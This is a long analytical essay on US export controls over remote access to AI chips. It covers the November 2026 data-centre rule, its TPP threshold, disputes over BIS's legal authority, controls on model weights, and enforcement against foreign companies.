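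The main provision is a new section of the EAR, 15 CFR 744.24. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer covered items if the person responsible has "knowledge" that the items are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for certain companies. The data centre can be in any country.

The rule covers AI chips (entry 3A090), computers containing them (4A090), and related software and technology. It also covers items in the related ".z" paragraphs, which perform like AI chips but fall under another heading of the control list, such as encryption. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, which has its own paragraph in the chip entry. Suppliers cannot use the usual allowance for small amounts of American content. According to Morrison Foerster, a company that builds covered American chips into a foreign server still needs a licence if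 it knows that the server is for a restricted use.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. A supplier cannot ignore strong signs that a data centre will serve a Chinese developer just because nobody has confirmed it. The test applies at the time of the transaction, so a supplier who reasonably expected the chips to serve a Malaysian bank does not break the rule if the operator later finds a different customer. BIS can also tell a company directly that it needs a licence for particular items.

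The restricted customers are companies that already needed a licence to buy AI chips anywhere, meaning those whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This test would not cover a German company's office in Shanghai, but Jones Day describes the rule as also covering customers located in the listed countries.

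A data centre can also serve a restricted company indirectly. If a Singaporean AI company with no Chinese parent rents 900 chips to train a model for a company in Shenzhen, the computing power is "for" the Shenzhen company, even though the data centre has no contract with it. Holland & Knight notes that BIS extends this to customers who help train models for restricted companies or provide models to them. Read literally, that could include a European developer that supplies one model to a Chinese client but does most of its business elsewhere.

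The rule excludes commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products to shoppers, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers them less dangerous. To qualify, the computing power must be used only to rank, filter or suggest existing content, and the supplier must send BIS a report naming the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks the supplier has made. BIS has posted instructions for these reports. A video company could rent 2,000 chips under the exclusion to choose clips for its users, but it would lose the exclusion if it also used those chips at night to run a chatbot, because a chatbot generates new content.

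BIS will review licence applications case by case, which is more favourable than the presumption of denial it applies to sales of most AI chips to Chinese companies. A Chinese developer may therefore have a better chance of renting many powerful chips under licence than of buying them.

### Calculating the threshold

Aggregate TPP is the combined total processing performance of a group of chips. WilmerHale explains that BIS counts the computing power available to restricted companies, so chips that serve only other customers do not count.

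An H100-class chip performs about 1,975 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Exceeding the threshold of 12,000,000 therefore takes 760 such chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each. The Vanguard USA estimates 750 chips because it uses a slightly higher TPP. It would take fewer of the newer chips, for example 380 if each had twice the TPP of an H100.

The hypothetical Malaysian data centre rents several thousand chips to its Chinese customer, which is far above the threshold. Smaller versions of the arrangement give different results:

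| Chips available to the Chinese developer | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 at one data centre | 11,060,000 | No |
| 900 at one data centre | 14,220,000 | Yes |
| 450 at each of two linked data centres | 14,220,000 | Yes |
| 450 at each of two separate data centres | 7,110,000 at each | No |

Data centres are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. They do not have to be close together, since a digital connection is enough. Two sites that let the customer use their 900 chips as one system would meet this definition, but having the same owner would not seem to be sufficient alone.

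Staying below the threshold does not always remove the need for a licence. Any new delivery to Malaysia needs one because of its destination, however few chips it contains. BIS also maintains that an older provision, section 744.23, already requires a licence to export chips on behalf of a restricted company, including when that company will remotely use more than half of a data centre's computing power. On BIS's reading, the provision applies if the Chinese developer rents 700 chips in a data centre that has 1,000 (70%), but not in one that has 2,000 (35%).

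Nvidia seems to have had a similar test in mind in November 2026, when it told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. Meeting that demand does not guarantee compliance with the new rule. An operator with 5,000 H100s that rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese developer keeps 60% of its capacity for others but provides the developer with 31.6 million TPP, more than two and a half times the threshold.

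It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers who each rent a small number of chips. WilmerHale describes the total as the access companies covered by the rule receive. On that reading, two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 chips each would together exceed the threshold. Katten advises operators to track the total for each customer group, which suggests separate counts. A cautious operator would count all these customers' chips together until BIS clarifies the rule.

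The threshold is less than half the computing power that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export without a licence as a low-volume order. The new rule limits how much computing power a customer can use at one time, but not for how long. Even so, the threshold rules out the largest training runs. If 759 H100s ran continuously at a fifth of their maximum 8-bit speed, a plausible rate for training, they would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the proposed FRONTIER Act would define a frontier model. They could complete 10²⁴ operations, enough for a substantial model, in about 39 days.

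### When the customer changes

Chips that a data centre installed lawfully can later need a licence even if nobody moves them, because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer. Whoever makes the change needs the licence, even an operator that had no part in importing the chips (National Law Review, 2026; WilmerHale).

Suppose the Malaysian operator installed 900 H100s in 2025 for a European drug company. The contract ends in March 2027, and a Chinese AI developer offers to rent all 900. The servers would stay in the same racks and the operator would still own them, but it would need a BIS licence to accept the offer. If it rented them to a Japanese carmaker instead, section 744.24 would not apply.

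An operator can also cross the threshold without taking on a new customer. A Chinese developer with 700 chips might ask for another 100, which would bring the total to 12.64 million TPP. Or a Chinese company might buy the drug company, which is already a customer. The operator would be providing the same computing power as before, but the customer would now have a restricted parent, so the operator would probably need a licence to continue.

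Under a control on shipments, a supplier can do most of its checking before the servers leave the factory. But for as long as an operator subject to section 744.24 has the chips, it has to keep track of its customers, their owners and how much computing power they use.

### Services that began before the rule

Under the rule, a data centre that was already providing significant computing power to restricted companies before publication has 90 days to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Counting from 19 November 2026, that period ends on 17 February 2027. The operator must have the licence by then, so meeting the deadline also depends on how quickly BIS decides.

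*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), says that an operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". Such restrictions could make it hard to buy more servers. However, WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition operators would breach by continuing without a licence. BIS also does not define "significant" for this purpose, although the term probably means more than 12,000,000 TPP.

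Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that it is uncertain which arrangements qualify for the transition period. For example, an operator might have signed a contract in October 2026 but not switched on the service until December. It is also unclear how the rule treats recommender systems. The rule excludes them from the licence requirement, but Katten finds a passage in BIS's explanation suggesting that data centres serving them may continue operating for 90 days but then need a licence.

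Applying for permission to continue could also expose an operator to penalties for past conduct, because the application may give BIS evidence that the operator should have asked earlier. If a Chinese developer has been using more than half of the operator's capacity, BIS may consider the original export unlawful under section 744.23. BIS urges companies in that position to report themselves, though Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first.

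### Notices and customer checks

BIS cannot inspect every foreign data centre, so it makes suppliers pass on the rules and collect information. When a supplier sells covered items without needing a licence, it must tell the recipient in writing that using them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to restricted companies will require one. The notice must also say that whoever makes that change in use has to obtain the licence, and that the recipient must follow BIS's guidance on checking customers. An operator that has received the notice will find it hard to claim later that it did not know the rule.

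The supplier must also obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, and be able to show it to BIS. It needs to know whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of those customers, which is a broader question than where they are headquartered. For example, an investor in Shanghai might control a London-registered company that has no Chinese parent. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may want suppliers to consider such control when they identify the ultimate parent.

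If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use. The supplier then has to resolve the doubt or obtain a licence before it ships the servers. A Malaysian operator may therefore have to either tell its American supplier who its customers are or go without the next delivery.

Katten suggests several terms for data-centre contracts. Customers would state what they will use the chips for and promise not to resell the capacity to restricted companies. The operator would have the right to audit them and suspend their access. Banks that finance data centres could treat a breach of export law as a default on the loan. Lenders may therefore end up enforcing export law against companies that never deal with BIS.

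### The burden on operators

The rule places a heavy burden on companies outside the United States. An operator may know its direct customer but not that customer's clients, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that existing contracts may not entitle the operator to ask about them. The customer may also have promised its clients confidentiality. American companies face similar work for data centres they operate abroad, because section 744.24 has no exception for them.

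BIS replies that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese developer already needed a licence to buy the chips, and BIS says it is now treating remote access more like physical shipments. The threshold is also high enough that a small customer, such as a Shenzhen start-up renting 50 H100s for a week, would not by itself bring a data centre near the limit.

This reply is a better reason to check large customers than to check everyone. To show that restricted companies use fewer than 760 chips in total, an operator may have to find out who is behind hundreds of small accounts. Operators in Europe can still sell to ordinary customers without a licence, but only after checking that they are ordinary.

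### Splitting capacity between data centres

A Chinese developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of three operators, for a total of 2,100 chips, nearly three times the number that triggers the rule at one data centre. The government addresses this kind of splitting with the provision on linked data centres, which is fairly strong when one operator pools the capacity of several sites. But if the developer itself connected servers from three companies, each operator might see only a customer below the limit.

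Splitting chips between sites makes it harder to train a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and slow connections waste much of their time. Running a finished model is easier to split, because each site can answer its own share of users' requests without contacting the others. The developer could also use the sites for separate experiments. Splitting is therefore a less serious gap in a control on training very large models than in a control on using them, and BIS is concerned about both.

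Operators may be able to separate some of their computing power legally. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to keep the computing power for restricted customers apart from the rest. This could keep an operator below the threshold, but it could also make the service less useful to a customer who wants to train one large model.

### Losing customers to other chips

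Operators that depend on Chinese customers may look for chips that come with fewer conditions. The Semiconductor Industry Association raised a similar concern about another proposal, the Chip Security Act, which would require security features on the chips themselves. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its chief executive John Neuffer warned that costly and unproven features could undermine global trust in American semiconductors. He was not discussing section 744.24, but foreign buyers may also hesitate to buy chips whose permitted uses depend on the US government.

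The government says it still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. Defenders of the rule can add that losing sales to data centres that would mainly serve Chinese AI developers is an intended result. The loss would matter more if operators also bought non-American chips for their other customers, because the United States would then have less influence over the whole data centre.

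How many operators would switch depends on whether suppliers outside the United States can offer enough good chips. Even a Chinese chip might fall under the foreign direct product rule, although American officials would find its supply harder to control. The rule is too recent for sales figures to show whether customers are leaving.

### Seeing who uses a server

A data centre operator sees an account, a payment and a stream of data, which may not reveal the real user. A Chinese developer could set up a company in Singapore with a local director and rent chips through it. That company could also resell the capacity to another company, and the operator might then have accurate records about its own customer without learning who trained the model.

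The government's main reply is to make the supplier resolve doubts about its customers. A data centre that cannot explain who its customers are may lose access to new chips, so it has a reason to find out. BIS also says it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or Entity List designations. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

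These measures work better against a careless operator than against a customer with convincing false papers. Investigators can still look for large rentals. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 760 chips would cost about $13 million a year, an odd expense for a new company with two employees and no product. Malaysia's figures on power use may show that a data centre is running more chips than it has declared, but they don't show whose model the chips are training.

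## Does export law reach computing power, software and model weights

When a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia, only data crosses the border, and lawyers disagree about whether export law covers the rental. Those who think American law still applies to a chip after it is exported say that law can also govern who uses it. Opponents regard the rental as a service that a Malaysian company sells to a Chinese one. Some American lawyers also doubt that Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) authority to regulate such rentals.

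### What counts as an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export mainly as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. Emailing a controlled design file to Shanghai is therefore an export, as is mailing it on a disk. CustomsMobile's *§ 734.14* similarly defines a re-export as a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. A change of use or user can be an in-country transfer even if the item doesn't move.

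A person can also export technology or source code, the form of a program that people write and read, by releasing it to a foreigner in the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague, the regulations treat this as an export to China. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) listed three ways to release technology: letting foreigners inspect equipment, exchanging information orally, and applying American know-how abroad. Renting a chip does not fit this list well, because the customer gets the results of a calculation without learning how the chip was made.

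Under a special rule in the definition of an export, someone in the United States can export a satellite by transferring control of it to a foreigner, even if the satellite stays where it is. There is no such rule for computers, so unless BIS writes one, a data-centre operator could argue that lending a computer is not an export.

### The cloud opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

Answering a company's question in January 2009, BIS concluded that selling computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (BIS 2009). A provider that also sent the customer controlled software or an unpublished technical manual would be exporting those things, but not the computer.

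BIS added that a provider was not the exporter of its customers' results and did not have to ask about the customers' nationality. A second opinion in January 2011, which BIS lists as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", concerned foreign IT staff at cloud companies. According to Burns (2013), employing them was not a problem because the provider was not an exporter.

Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found the 2009 opinion's reasoning somewhat inconsistent with normal export law. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) noted that the two opinions covered only a few situations and left customers responsible for compliance.

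BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software. Letting foreign customers run a program on an American server was not an export if they did not download it, even if they were foreign governments that would have needed a licence for their own copy. By the same logic, an American developer that lets someone in China use its AI model over the internet does not export the model.

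The 2009 opinion nevertheless left BIS some power over the use of computers. Americans still needed a licence for any service that they knew would directly assist certain missile programmes, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use computers exported under one licence exception, even remotely. This restriction applied even if the owner used the computer to provide a service outside the EAR. BIS waived it only for clouds in which nobody could tell which machine a customer was using.

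BIS thus distinguished the service from the machine, and could attach conditions to the machine. It later did so with AI chips, and according to Mondaq, licences for the Middle East usually barred Chinese companies from using the chips, physically or virtually.

### What the November 2026 rule regulates

The new rule relies on the same distinction. Section 744.24 requires a licence to send chips to certain data centres or to change how a data centre uses them, but does not mention a licence for the service. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) nevertheless describes the rule as restricting both the export of chips and their use abroad. WilmerHale says BIS appears to claim power over the service itself, and finds it unclear whether ECRA supports every part of the rule.

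BIS has its strongest case when a supplier is about to ship new chips, because the supplier is exporting or re-exporting an item. BIS has long required licences based on what a buyer will do with the goods, such as build missiles. It makes little difference that the buyer will rent the chips out.

If the chips are already in the data centre, BIS has to show that taking on a Chinese customer is an in-country transfer. A change of use is enough to meet the definition, but an operator could reply that it is still selling computing power and that only the customer is new. BIS might then call the customer a new end user, but the EAR define an end user as someone abroad who receives and uses the item, and a remote customer never receives the chips. A court could rule for either side, although BIS would have a better case if the operator switched a whole building from web hosting to training models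 for one Chinese developer.

BIS has the least support in the text when an operator continues to serve a Chinese customer it had before the rule, because nobody ships the chips or changes their use. This may explain why BIS threatens only future export restrictions against operators that miss the 90-day deadline. It can restrict their next purchase of chips without claiming power over the service.

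The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States because it is tied to exports. National Law Review points out that chips installed there have not left the country, so section 744.24 does not cover them. An operator in Malaysia may therefore need a licence to rent 900 H100s to a Chinese developer, while an operator in Virginia could rent out the same computing power without one under this rule.

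### Did the 2023 rule already cover rented chips?

The sharpest dispute is over whether section 744.23 already covered large rentals before the new rule. BIS says it did, citing the phrase "for an entity", which took effect in November 2023. In the explanation published with the new rule, which Holland & Knight quote, BIS says that the licence requirement "is not, and has never been limited" to chips delivered to Chinese and other restricted companies. On this reading, a licence was already required if such a company bought the chips indirectly or was going to use more than half of a data centre's capacity.

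National Law Review objects that this makes the ban on such rentals retroactive.

BIS can point to the wording, since "for" is broader than "to". A Singaporean middleman who buys servers on behalf of a Beijing company is plainly buying them for that company. A data centre built for one Chinese customer that has reserved every chip for the life of the hardware is a similar case. But the argument weakens as the customer's share of the chips falls towards half, because the phrase contains no percentage.

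BIS's conduct at the time also counts against its reading. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023) reports that when BIS issued the October 2023 rules, it asked the public how it should address rented computing. BIS accepted comments until 18 December, a month after the phrase took effect. It seems to have had little reason to ask if the rule had already dealt with the largest rentals. BIS could answer that it was asking about services in general, including the many customers who rent only a small part of a data centre.

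In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies. The agency warned that such sales could break the law if the supplier knew the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. According to Mondaq, the training is a warning sign, not a violation in itself. If a data centre that mainly served Chinese companies already needed a licence for its chips, the model's purpose should not have mattered. BIS could say the guidance explained different provisions, but a supplier reading it would hardly have guessed that a general ban was also in force.

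Outside lawyers generally agreed. Baker McKenzie (2026) wrote in January that BIS had not broadly regulated remote access in the past. After the rule appeared, The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) said that earlier controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) more cautiously says that the earlier rules "arguably" did not prevent such access. Law firms advise the companies that would have to pay the fines, but their view is consistent with the published opinions and guidance.

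### Fair notice

The US Constitution requires the government to give people fair notice of what the law forbids before it punishes them. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Labor Department's new reading of its overtime rules, under which drug companies would have owed their sales staff years of back pay. The department had never before objected to the companies not paying overtime, and the companies had no reason to expect the change. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Court added that judges should defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the text is genuinely ambiguous, and not if the reading creates unfair surprise.

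A supplier that BIS tried to fine for a 2024 sale could cite both cases. It would have a good defence if its customer had planned to rent 55% of the chips to Chinese companies. The defence would be weaker if a Chinese company had chosen and paid for the chips and was their only user, because even a narrow reading of "for" might cover that sale. Criminal charges would be harder to bring because prosecutors must prove that the supplier acted wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, and they can reach twice the value of the transaction.

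The dispute also affects companies that had no part in the original sale. The EAR forbid anyone to use, service, finance or sell an item they know was exported illegally. According to Mondaq, BIS has used this provision to warn companies against Huawei's AI chips. If BIS is right about the 2023 phrase, a repair company that knows a data centre's history could break the law by servicing its servers.

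Fair notice is much less of an obstacle for sales since November 2026, because BIS has published its interpretation. A supplier can still argue that the interpretation is wrong.

### What the Remote Access Security Act suggests about existing law

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give BIS express power over remote access, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. Its sponsor, Lawler, also offered the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

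U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) would add remote access to the exports, re-exports and in-country transfers that ECRA requires the President to control. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Baker McKenzie infers that the bill might not affect all cloud services.

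Critics of the November rule argue that if ECRA already covered remote access, Congress would not need the bill to add it. The debate in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) supports them. Lawler told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Representative Michael Baumgartner said the bill would let the Commerce Department require a licence when a Chinese company rented controlled chips in an overseas data centre. BIS has now imposed that requirement without the bill. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) says that BIS has no authority to require a licence for such access.

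The critics can also cite *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), in which the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco. The agency had denied for decades that it had this power, and Congress had passed several tobacco laws on that understanding.

Defenders of the rule can reply that a bill may merely clarify an existing power. Representative Gabe Amo, who also supported the bill, told the House that current law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. A vote by one chamber in 2026 is also weak evidence of what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018. In the tobacco case, Congress had enacted laws, but the Senate has not passed this bill.

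The bill would also go well beyond the November rule. It would cover chips in the United States and software that customers use without downloading. BIS could bar an offender from all remote use of controlled items. The bill would add remote access to ECRA's inspection and seizure provision, which would matter mostly for servers on American soil. Congress could want these wider powers even if BIS already had the narrower one.

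The bill is therefore fairly good evidence that BIS lacks a general power over cloud services, but poor evidence that BIS cannot control a shipment of chips to a data centre. A court interpreting ECRA could give some weight to an agency's long-held view, but here that view is the one in the 2009 opinion.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress may settle the matter in a different bill. The AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling Blackwell-class AI chips, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that in November 2026 the White House added provisions on Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centres.

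On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved including the bill in the final defence package, according to Eastland. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed. As of 4 December, Congress had not yet passed the package, so the data-centre provisions were not law.

If the bills become law, their wording will determine whether BIS gains power over the service or only firmer support for its control of the chips. They are less likely to settle the dispute about sales between 2023 and 2026. Suppliers could cite the new law as further evidence that the old one had a gap, and BIS could answer that Congress knew about the November rule and chose to reinforce it.

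### The control on model weights

A developer that cannot rent enough chips may look for a finished model instead. The model's weights are a file, so sending them from San Francisco to Beijing fits the definition of an export far better than renting out a chip does. The difficulty is deciding which files to control and detecting when someone sends them.

The AI Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, controlled the weights of only certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers have not published the weights. A new entry on the control list, 4E091, covered such models if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless they were less capable than the best model with published weights.

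The same rule extended the foreign direct product rule to weights, so controlled weights would be subject to the EAR anywhere in the world. If the Chinese developer in the hypothetical Malaysian data centre had trained a model above the threshold and downloaded it to Beijing, the United States could have treated the download as an unlicensed re-export under the 2025 rule.

Because BIS rescinded the rule, the hypothetical developer can download its model without breaching any American control written specifically for weights. The United States does restrict the computing power used to produce such a model.

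Unpublished weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR as technology or software, like most unpublished technical files, even though entry 4E091 has been removed. An American developer would probably need a licence to send such weights to a company on the Entity List, or to anyone it knew would use them to build certain weapons.

It may also store them abroad in encrypted form without exporting them, because section 734.18 does not count some transmissions that stay encrypted from sender to recipient as exports. TIMEWELL points out that this exclusion covers securing one's own data across borders, not borrowing computing power, and that its text does not contain the word "cloud".

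### Published software and free speech

Published software is generally not subject to the EAR, with a few exceptions such as some encryption software. Publishing means making software available to the public without restricting its further distribution, for example on an open website. An American developer may therefore post a model's weights online for everyone, including companies on the Entity List, but may need a licence to send unpublished weights to one of those companies. The exemption exists partly because requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download would achieve little. It also avoids a conflict with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech.

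That conflict arose over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The government told him he needed an export licence, and he sued. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California ruled for him, two to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas. It also held that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because officials had too much discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The full court withdrew the decision in order to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* therefore has little force as a precedent, though lawyers still cite its reasoning.

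Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter containing code but required a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange information. But because code also makes computers do things, the court said the government could regulate that function if it had a substantial interest and did not restrict more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the rules met this test.

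No court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. Developers can argue that they are, because researchers publish weights so that others can study and improve them, much as Bernstein wanted to publish his program. The government can reply that nobody reads hundreds of billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks, so weights are more like object code than source code. Even if weights are speech, a narrow control on a dangerous model could be lawful under *Junger*.

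A licence requirement for publishing weights would face the strongest First Amendment challenge, because it would resemble the prior restraint in *Bernstein*. A developer selling unpublished weights to one foreign customer would have a weaker claim. An operator renting out chips would have an even weaker one, because the licence requirement applies to the machines regardless of what customers compute on them.

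### Cargo, computing and files compared

Export law developed mainly around cargo. The same rules work differently for rented computing and for files:

| | Cargo | Rented computing | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the transfer? | The exporter, the carrier and customs officers | The operator, though it may not know the real user | The sender and the recipient, and often nobody else |
| Who can stop it? | Officials where the goods are, or the carrier | The operator, or the supplier by withholding more chips | The holder of the file, before a copy leaves |
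| What can officials seize? | The chips | The servers, if the country where they stand allows it | A drive or a server holding one copy |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, if somebody finds the chips and can recover them | Partly, since the operator can end access but the customer keeps its results | Rarely, because the recipient can make more copies |
| Who is liable under US law? | The exporter or re-exporter, and anyone who knowingly helps | A supplier that knows of the restricted use and an operator that changes the use, though lawyers dispute how far this extends to the service | Whoever sends an unpublished file without a required licence |

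Files are the hardest to stop because they travel quickly. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they fill about 671 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer them in about nine minutes. Customs officers could seize the drive at an airport, but the sender could still transmit the original that evening.

Authorities have more time to act when computing is rented. A developer using 759 H100s would need about 39 days to complete 10²⁴ operations at the speed assumed earlier, and the operator could cut off its access at any point in that time. But developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of a model partway through training. If the operator ended access on day 30, the developer could take its latest checkpoint to another data centre and finish the remaining nine days or so of work there.

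Liability for rented computing currently falls mainly on the companies that supply and run the chips, although the EAR also forbid anyone from causing or soliciting a violation. The Remote Access Security Act would make the customer's own use of the chips a controlled activity. Under the act, a Chinese developer that rented chips without a required licence could break American law even if it had completely deceived the operator.

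## What can be enforced against people and goods beyond the border

If the Malaysian data-centre company in the hypothetical shipment ignored American law, no American officer could switch off its servers without Malaysia's consent. An American rule can therefore legally bind a foreign company even when nobody has the power to enforce it where the company is.

The United States works around this problem mainly by withholding things it controls at home, such as new chips, business with American companies and safe entry to the country. How well this works depends on how much the targeted company or person needs them.

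### Cutting off supplies

BIS cannot close a foreign company, but it can put the company on the Entity List, require a licence for anyone to send it American goods, and then refuse the licence. This requires much less evidence than a criminal conviction. BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests (Federal Register, 2025).

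A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which companies are listed. It adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one (Federal Register, 2024), so a single department can keep a company on the list.

The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* explains that BIS treats any dealing with a listed company as a warning sign, although a listing is not a blanket ban. Many suppliers will avoid such a company altogether, and it may also struggle to get spare parts for equipment it already owns.

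A denial order is harsher. It bars a named person or company from taking part in transactions involving items subject to the EAR, and bars others from supplying them with such items. BIS can issue a temporary order without a hearing to prevent an imminent violation. It can also impose a longer order as a penalty or after certain convictions.

The case of the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE shows how powerful a denial order can be. In 2017 ZTE admitted sending American equipment to Iran illegally. In April 2018 BIS activated a seven-year denial order after concluding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks because it could not replace its American parts. It agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, and BIS lifted the order in July.

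BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular sale now needs a licence. In August 2022 BIS used one to stop Nvidia from selling A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence, weeks before it published the first general chip controls. Such a letter takes effect immediately and needs no public notice, but it works best on a company that already intends to obey, and would mostly alert a smuggler that BIS was watching.

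Suppliers can also act on suspicion, without a government order. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a case against three men who allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, using invented buyers in Thailand. About 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. One company's compliance checks stopped the purchase, and a second order for 500 servers also failed.

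A supplier has good reason to be careful, because it may face penalties if it ignores warning signs. But it also earns money from every sale, and false papers may satisfy it. If a supplier drops a customer by mistake, the customer has no right to a hearing unless its contract provides one.

### Penalties on companies with American assets

BIS can fine a foreign company, but it may be unable to collect unless the company has American assets or wants to keep doing business with the United States. American companies received the largest recent penalties for sending chip technology to China.

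Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay $95 million to BIS, plus criminal fines and forfeitures. In a plea agreement, it admitted that employees had transferred sensitive design technology to a Chinese university. The US government believes the university builds supercomputers for simulating nuclear explosions, according to Gerut.

In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million civil penalty against Applied Materials for illegally shipping chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. The equipment was worth $126 million, and the penalty was twice that, the most ECRA allows for large transactions. BIS did not have to collect anything in South Korea because the parent company is in California.

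In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over chip technology for China, and these two penalties make up $347 million of that. Neither case was about AI chips. The fines may make other companies more careful, but they did not bring back the software or the machines.

The government can often reach a foreign company's money more easily than its servers. A company without American offices may still use American banks. If it deposits the proceeds of a smuggling offence in a foreign bank, federal forfeiture law can let the government take the same amount from that bank's account in the United States. The foreign bank then has to recover the loss from its customer.

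### Arrest and extradition

American officers can arrest a foreign suspect who enters the United States, even if he is only visiting. Prosecutors often keep an indictment secret until then so that he has no warning. If he stays abroad, they have to ask the country he is in to arrest him and surrender him for trial, which is called extradition.

The United States has extradition treaties with Malaysia and Singapore, but not with China or Taiwan. Chinese law also forbids the extradition of Chinese citizens. In 2023 American prosecutors accused a former Apple engineer of stealing code for self-driving cars, but he had already fled to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Five Cases*.

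Even with a treaty, most countries extradite people only for conduct that would also be a crime under their own law, a rule called dual criminality. The rule makes export controls harder to enforce because countries restrict different goods and destinations.

In 2009 French police arrested Majid Kakavand, an Iranian engineer, at the request of the United States. American prosecutors accused him of buying electronic parts through a company in Kuala Lumpur and sending them to Iran. A Paris court refused to extradite him in 2010, and he returned to Iran. The court did not accept that the parts had the military uses that would have made the sales a crime in France.

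A suspect who defeats an extradition request may still be arrested elsewhere. Lim Yong Nam, a Singaporean, was accused of helping to send 6,000 American radio modules to Iran, some of which ended up in roadside bombs in Iraq. In 2012 Singapore's High Court refused his extradition because the American charge did not match an extraditable crime in Singapore. Two years later he travelled to Indonesia, which arrested and eventually extradited him. He pleaded guilty in Washington and received a 40-month sentence.

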